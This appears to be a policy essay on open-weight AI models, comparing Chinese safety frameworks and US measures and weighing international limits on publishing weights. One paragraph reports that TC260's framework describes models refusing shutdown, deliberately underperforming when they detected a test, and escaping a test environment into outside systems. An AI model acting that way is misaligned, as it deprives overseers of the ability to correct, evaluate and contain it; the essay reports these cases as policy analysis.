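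A closed laboratory also keeps control of its newer models even after an open-weight model approaches one of its older ones. When GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview, Anthropic already had Mythos 5, which scored much higher on the same kind of test. The laboratory's caution therefore limits access to the newest abilities for a few months at a time, which is still useful.

Followers have started to copy the caution as well. Zhipu gave vetted security partners two weeks with GLM-5.3 before publishing it and promised to harden GLM-5.4 before releasing the weights. Moonshot removed security material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. These steps were small, but both companies took them soon after their models became good enough at hacking to alarm people. The norm may be getting stronger among the followers while it weakens among the leaders.

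### Inspection and defence

The case for openness as a safety measure rests partly on outside testing. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, makes this case in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), objecting that the makers of closed models set the safety rules alone, that outsiders find the rules hard to audit, and that users can't adjust them. Nobody needed DeepSeek's permission to run its models and measure how often they repeated Party positions, whereas outsiders can test a closed model only in the ways its owner allows.

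The main reply, which TC260 gives in the same passage, is that users can remove an open model's safeguards and the developer can't repair every copy. An outside tester's discovery can therefore improve only the next version. The British and American institutes published their warning about K3 before its weights were public, and Moonshot then uploaded them a day early, as Cheung and Wang note.

The House committee found that the security properties of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. Testers can see how a model behaves in the situations they try, but without the training data they can't check how its developer trained it to behave in others.

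Most of the benefit of inspection doesn't require releasing the weights to everyone. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiered release, in which developers share strong models under suitable conditions and hold them back when there is a credible threat. Zhipu could, for example, give its weights to universities and testing institutes under contract. Some recipients might leak them, but a criminal would have to find a leaked copy rather than download the weights from a public site.

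Defenders lose more than inspectors do when a developer limits access to approved users. Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 to analyse its break-in without applying for access during the emergency, because the model was already public. The volunteers who maintain much of the world's software would rarely be on a developer's list of approved users. Wider defensive use is therefore a better argument for publication than inspection is, though it is harder to measure.

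### China's own safety rules

Version 2.0 of TC260's framework, published in September 2025, is non-binding guidance. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call it the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks from open weights. The framework identifies two dangers in open models: a defect in a base model can spread to everything people build on it, and criminals can more easily train malicious models of their own. In response, it proposes only a more careful assessment of how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying.

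Version 2.0 is more specific about catastrophic risks. It warns that terrorists could learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from AI systems, and it recommends excluding sensitive material on these weapons from training data. To prevent people from losing control of AI, it suggests "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Only the training data recommendation would do much to make open-weight models safer, because the excluded material is missing from every unmodified copy, whereas a developer can't remotely shut down a model running on someone else's machine.

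Xi spoke about loss of control in Shanghai in July 2026, and officials have since repeated the theme. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 released") reports that TC260 issued version 3.0 on 14 September, under the guidance of the internet regulator. The framework's guiding principle of strengthening risk awareness and ensuring controllability closely follows Xi's speech. TC260 also wants to keep AI "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下), a phrase China's commerce ministry used a month later to defend its draft export list.

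In Version 3.0, TC260 describes models that refused to shut down when told to, models that deliberately did worse when they noticed a test, and at least one model that broke out of a test environment and into outside systems. The last example may refer to the break-in at Hugging Face. TC260 also warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement and that people may not be able to predict or control the result. Western safety researchers have the same concerns.

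Remler, writing before version 3.0 came out, argues that Chinese AI governance serves political control rather than safety in the Western sense. There is good evidence for part of this. Version 2.0 listed challenges to the existing social order as a risk, and version 3.0 lists foreign export controls that cut off chips and software. But a government can want obedient chatbots and also fear a model that ignores shutdown commands, so a shared rule about shutdown does not require agreement about how obedient chatbots should be.

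Chinese laboratories have published some risk tests, such as Moonshot's on K3.1 Pro and Zhipu's on GLM-5.3, but they ran the tests themselves and chose what to report. Remler accuses Chinese developers of systematically spending too little on safeguards, and cites a finding that DeepSeek-R1 refused harmful hacking requests less than half as often as GPT-4o or Claude Opus 4.5. R1 is now an old model, and the newer laboratory reports are more detailed than anything DeepSeek published with it, but disclosure is still voluntary.

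### Whether other countries could share the rules

TC260 tends to turn its guidance into formal standards. Four months after version 1.0, the committee published a draft list of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, are now in force. Ten days after version 2.0, it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding rules much faster than the United States would.

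The grading system is a poor fit for published weights, however. It rates a system by how intelligent it is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. A bank can assess all three for its own chatbot, but when Moonshot uploads a model, it knows only the first, because other people will decide the other two. The commerce ministry's draft list sets thresholds for compute, size and rank that a developer can check before uploading, but these are weak guides to danger.

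In the television interview *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng of China University of Political Science and Law described version 3.0 as a ruler regulators can use to measure companies, though it isn't mandatory. The interviewer mentioned new red lines for how people download and use open models. But a limit that other countries could share would have to cover what companies publish.

TC260 may not have meant its frameworks for other countries. Sheehan and Singer concluded that version 2.0 was mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, and did not lay the groundwork for an international agreement. Version 3.0 goes a little further by calling for research into common rules on catastrophic risks and for cooperation through WAICO. But all 29 of WAICO's first signatories were non-Western states, as He points out, so the United States would probably not negotiate there.

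### What Washington can do about published weights

American law has so far not restricted published weights. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export rule from January 2025 that was later withdrawn, exempted them, so it could not have stopped the spread of K3 even if it had taken effect. Cheung and Wang had found no replacement by August 2026. China's draft export list contains a similar exemption, so the two governments have separately arrived at the rule that control ends at publication.

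By July 2026, discussion in Washington had moved to banning open-weight models by country of origin or requiring origin labels. A ban could stop American cloud companies from hosting Kimi and large firms from building on it, but it would not stop criminals or anyone outside the United States from using it. In late September and early October, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks with a Chinese-made hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, according to public reports cited by the House committee.

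A ban would also be hard to enforce, even against honest companies. The committee compares Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress paid $5 billion to remove and replace. But a model is harder for inspectors to find than a radio on a tower, because people can rename it and build it into other products, and its new users may never learn where it came from.

The Trump administration was considering a milder step in November. Officials at the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed requiring companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, three people told Reuters in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). The requirement would apply to Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. The aim was to discourage the use of Chinese models without new restrictions that would anger industry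 or Beijing. Disclosure might embarrass well-known companies into switching, but it would miss any company that doesn't know which models its suppliers use. Customers would also learn where a model came from, but not whether it is dangerous.

Most American measures target dependence on China, and few would limit who can obtain a dangerous model. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding company Anysphere used Chinese models for customer assistance, programming and taking inventory. These uses may create a security problem for the companies, but none helps anyone build a weapon. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer on its trade blacklist for copying American models,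 and was relying on competition from American open models and limits on official purchases.

On 1 September, Congress advanced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which would promote American open models and publicise the risks of those from adversaries. Global Times' *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026) reported on the bill while mocking Washington's anxiety. If the bill worked, American companies would depend less on Alibaba, but criminals would have more strong models to download.

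Measures against distillation could do more for staged access. American labs accuse Chinese ones of training on their models' outputs on an industrial scale. Zhou describes how Anthropic responded in October by preventing users from editing their conversation history, which makes it harder to extract Claude's reasoning. If this slows Chinese developers, defenders get a longer head start. Chan (2026), in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, doubts that such measures would slow them much. He points out that companies struggle to tell distillation from ordinary use, and thinks K3 came too close to the best American models for copying alone to explain its performance.

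The CNAS report *Red Lines* recommends testing Chinese models rather than banning them. It calls for the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment of each major Chinese model within 72 hours of release. It also recommends official alerts about vulnerabilities, testing guidelines for American companies that host Chinese models, and monthly meetings with allies. Remler complained that the department had published only three assessments, all late, and admitted that the threat requires stronger tools, such as tighter export controls.

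The government moved faster on K3, with a preliminary assessment a week after the model went on sale. If Chinese companies keep selling models before publishing the weights, a 72-hour test would usually be finished while Beijing could still stop the upload. Remler did not intend the test for Beijing, and calls those who favour safety cooperation with China "willfully ignorant" of how the Party uses the subject. But Chinese officials would see a public warning anyway, and it may be the quickest way for the United States to influence Beijing's decision.

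### Could states agree on a limit?

China's commerce ministry has said that the country wants dialogue with others about the spread of AI technology and loss of control, on the basis of mutual respect and equality. A limit on publishing weights would be easier to verify in some ways than most arms control, because a company that broke it would do so publicly, whereas a state can hide a warhead. Inspections before release would also reveal little that the developer wasn't about to publish anyway. But a violation would be detected too late, because nobody can recall published weights.

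The two sides would first have to decide what to measure. Developers know a model's training compute and size in advance, but an inspector can read only the size from the published file. Tests of ability measure danger more directly than either. But testers already disagree by months about the same model, and they would have to test it as a criminal would use it, with its safeguards removed and after further training on dangerous material. Commey would have reviewers estimate the marginal risk separately for each group of users. That is the right quantity to measure, but both governments could argue about the estimates indefinitely.

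Someone would also have to do the checking. Chinese experts quoted in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) describe a system that combines companies' own assessments, outside verification and spot checks by regulators. One of them, an official at a centre under the internet regulator, said that China still lacks regular professional testing of how strong safeguards are and whether open-source components have hidden flaws. The United States has CAISI, and Remler would like it to receive $10–20 million a year for its work on Chinese models. Neither government would trust the other's testers to judge a model, so they would probably need to run the same tests separately and compare results.

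Even if the tests agreed, the leader and the follower would want different lines. Suppose an American company sells a closed model that crosses an agreed danger level, and a Chinese company reaches the same level four months later. A rule that allows publication once a closed model of equal ability has been on sale for W months would add a delay of

max(0, W − L),

where L is the follower's lag in months, here 4.

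| Rule | When the Chinese company may publish | Delay the rule adds |
|---|---|---|
| Never publish above the danger level | Never | Permanent |
| Wait until a closed equal has been on sale for 12 months | Month 12 | 8 months |
| Wait until a closed equal has been on sale for 3 months | Month 4 | None |

The three-month rule resembles the one that Moonshot adopted for hacking. It suits a company that trails the frontier because it restrains almost nothing. The permanent ban would require no sacrifice from OpenAI and Anthropic, which already keep their best models closed, and it would remove their cheapest competitors. Beijing would therefore probably see it as a trade measure. Amazon and Nvidia, which also publish weights, would have reason to object too.

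China would also notice that a limit on published weights could still let American agencies use stronger closed models against Chinese networks. Since TC260 counts export controls among the risks to AI safety, Beijing might ask for access to chips in return for accepting a limit, which is the opposite of what Remler recommends. China's position could change if it took the lead in AI. Remler expects leadership to give Chinese companies stronger reasons to protect their weights, and Beijing might then accept a strict limit because China's best models would stay closed anyway.

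A limit that only Washington and Beijing observed would last until a developer elsewhere caught up. K2 Horizon, from Abu Dhabi, was at least six months behind the leading American models, so the two governments could gain some months on their own but could not create a permanent barrier. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan describes existing rules as scattered, from voluntary guidelines to European law that is still taking effect, and wants them to converge on common standards.

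A narrower agreement on biological weapons is more likely to succeed. TC260 already recommends keeping weapons material out of training data, and a company earns almost nothing from a model's ability to help make a pathogen. Either government could test the published model without asking the other. Someone with suitable data could still train the knowledge back in, and nobody could directly confirm that the material had been left out without seeing the original data. Hacking would be much harder to cover because much of the ability comes with the programming skill that customers pay for, as K3.1 Pro showed.
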